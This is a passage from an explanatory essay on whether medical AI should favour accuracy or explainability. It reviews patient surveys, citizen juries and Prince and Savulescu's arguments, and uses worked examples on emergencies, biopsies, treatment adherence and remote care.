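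This does not fully explain the disagreement with the juries. Jurors could have chosen a system that was as accurate as human experts and partly explained, but only seven of the 72 votes in the medical settings went to it. However, its explanation showed only which factors mattered, not how, while the Danish survey offered AI whose advice was as explainable as a doctor's. The jurors also had days to think about what a wrong diagnosis would mean, whereas the survey respondents read a short introduction and described the best system only in words such as "significantly better".

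*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), the largest survey, collected questionnaires from 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. Of those who answered the question about this trade-off, 70.2% preferred an AI with "a high degree of accuracy" and understandable reasoning to one with "a higher accuracy" whose reasoning they could not follow. The share ranged from 63% in Asia to 81% in South America. The wording may matter even more here, because the question described both systems as accurate and patients may well have taken the gap to be small. The hospitals surveyed whoever was available and willing, so the patients may not represent their countries.

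When asked which kind of AI they preferred, 46.5% of the same patients chose one that almost never misses a diagnosis but often gives false alarms, and 36.3% chose the reverse. A hospital that compares models only by overall accuracy would ignore which kind of error patients prefer to avoid.

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, help to explain why the method of asking matters. In seven studies, they asked 2,475 people about AI in many fields, including medicine. Samples representative of the United States and Britain rated the importance of understanding an AI's decisions at about 3.7 out of 5, and people gave higher ratings when the stakes were high or the AI was allocating something scarce. But when people had to give up accuracy for an explanation, they put accuracy first, including under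 those two conditions. Similarly, 13 of the 36 jurors thought it at least fairly important to explain a decision about a kidney, yet 33 chose the system that gave no explanation.

Many patients do not want to rely on AI for a diagnosis. Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, asked 2,675 Americans to imagine that they needed a diagnosis, and 52.9% chose a human specialist over an AI clinic. Telling people that studies had proved the AI more accurate multiplied the odds of choosing it by 1.48, which would raise a 40% share to about 50%. Promising that their own doctor would explain the results and take them into account had no significant effect. However, that promise applied to results from either clinic, so the finding does not show how people would respond to an explanation of the AI's reasoning.

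These studies suggest that people want explanations when the AI is already good and the loss of accuracy seems small, but want accuracy when they can see the consequences of an error. To test this properly, researchers would have to state the difference in accuracy and vary it. The surveys and juries date from 2019 to 2023, and opinions may have changed as AI has become more familiar.

Doctors' preferences may differ from patients'. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI, but the physicians were not asked what they would give up for it. An opaque system is also a bigger problem for doctors, because they have to justify decisions that patients are used to leaving to someone else.

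### How stakes, urgency and checking change the choice

Prince and Savulescu argue that neither accuracy nor explanation should always take priority. In their view, an opaque model must be at least as accurate as doctors, but that alone does not usually justify using it. The situation must also favour its use, for example because the need is urgent, other care is lacking, or a doctor can review the advice with the patient.

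In one of Prince and Savulescu's examples, a woman has had pelvic pain for ten years. An opaque AI recommends a treatment plan that substantially reduces pain in 70% of patients, while her doctor suggests another that has a 50% chance of working but comes with an explanation. Prince and Savulescu would let her choose. After years without answers, she might value an explanation more than a better chance of relief, or she might just want the pain to stop. Letting her choose works because the decision affects mainly her. A hospital that buys one model to read everyone's scans cannot give each patient their preferred balance of accuracy and transparency.

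Explanations may also affect whether patients follow a treatment. Prince and Savulescu suggest that a patient with acne, who must take medication for months, might do better with a slightly less effective treatment that they understand. For example, if the AI's choice works for 70% of patients who take it properly, but only 60% do, it would help 42% of patients. If an explained alternative works for only 65% of those who take it properly, but 75% do, it would help about 49%. But Prince and Savulescu acknowledge that a doctor can often explain a treatment's benefits and side effects without knowing how the model selected it.

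A medical decision can be serious without being urgent. Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, is fatal, but patients usually live for 15 to 20 years after symptoms begin, so there is time to discuss a model's recommendation. High stakes alone do not favour either model, because they make it more important both to be right, which favours the accurate model, and to catch mistakes, which favours the transparent one. They do justify better testing and involving patients more in choosing their treatment.

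The case for accuracy is clearer in an emergency. Staff may have no time to study the model's reasons, so readability can hardly raise c. If they simply follow the advice, team accuracy equals the model's accuracy, and the opaque model in the worked example is better, at 90% against 87%. Doctors can also treat emergency patients without the usual consent, so an explanation for the patient can often wait. The hospital then relies heavily on earlier testing, since nobody will correct the model at the bedside.

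Readability also matters less when a later test can check the model's positive results, as a biopsy does for a lump that a network flags. But this does not catch the cancers the model misses, because patients it clears do not get a biopsy. If no one else examines the scans, a model that detects 870 of 1,000 cancers leaves 30 more women undiagnosed than one that detects 900.

A readable model is most useful when clinicians have time to think, no quick test can settle the question, and they know something relevant that the model may have got wrong. Choosing a long-term drug often meets all three conditions. The patient receives only one treatment, so nobody sees how the alternative would have worked, and the doctor may know that a test result in the record is misleading. Predicting breast cancer within five years meets only the first two, because a radiologist who sees what raised AsymMirai's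 score probably still cannot tell whether the score is right.

Where people have little access to care, the alternative to an opaque model may be no expert at all. Prince and Savulescu think this can justify using an opaque model in remote areas, even if it is less accurate there than in cities, as long as patients can ask a doctor to review the result. This is hard to reconcile with their rule that an opaque model must match doctors. It would be more consistent to compare the model with the care patients would otherwise get, although a health service could then use the model as an excuse not to send doctors.

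Hospitals may not always have to choose. Van der Veer and colleagues suggest running a simpler model beside a complex one and showing clinicians both results. Suppose the two models in the worked example answer yes or no and disagree about 900 of 10,000 patients. Given their accuracies, the opaque model must be right in 600 of those cases and the readable one in 300. Clinicians could concentrate on these 900 patients, but they would do better than the opaque model alone only if they were right about more than 600 of them. They would also get no warning about the 700 patients for whom both models are wrong.
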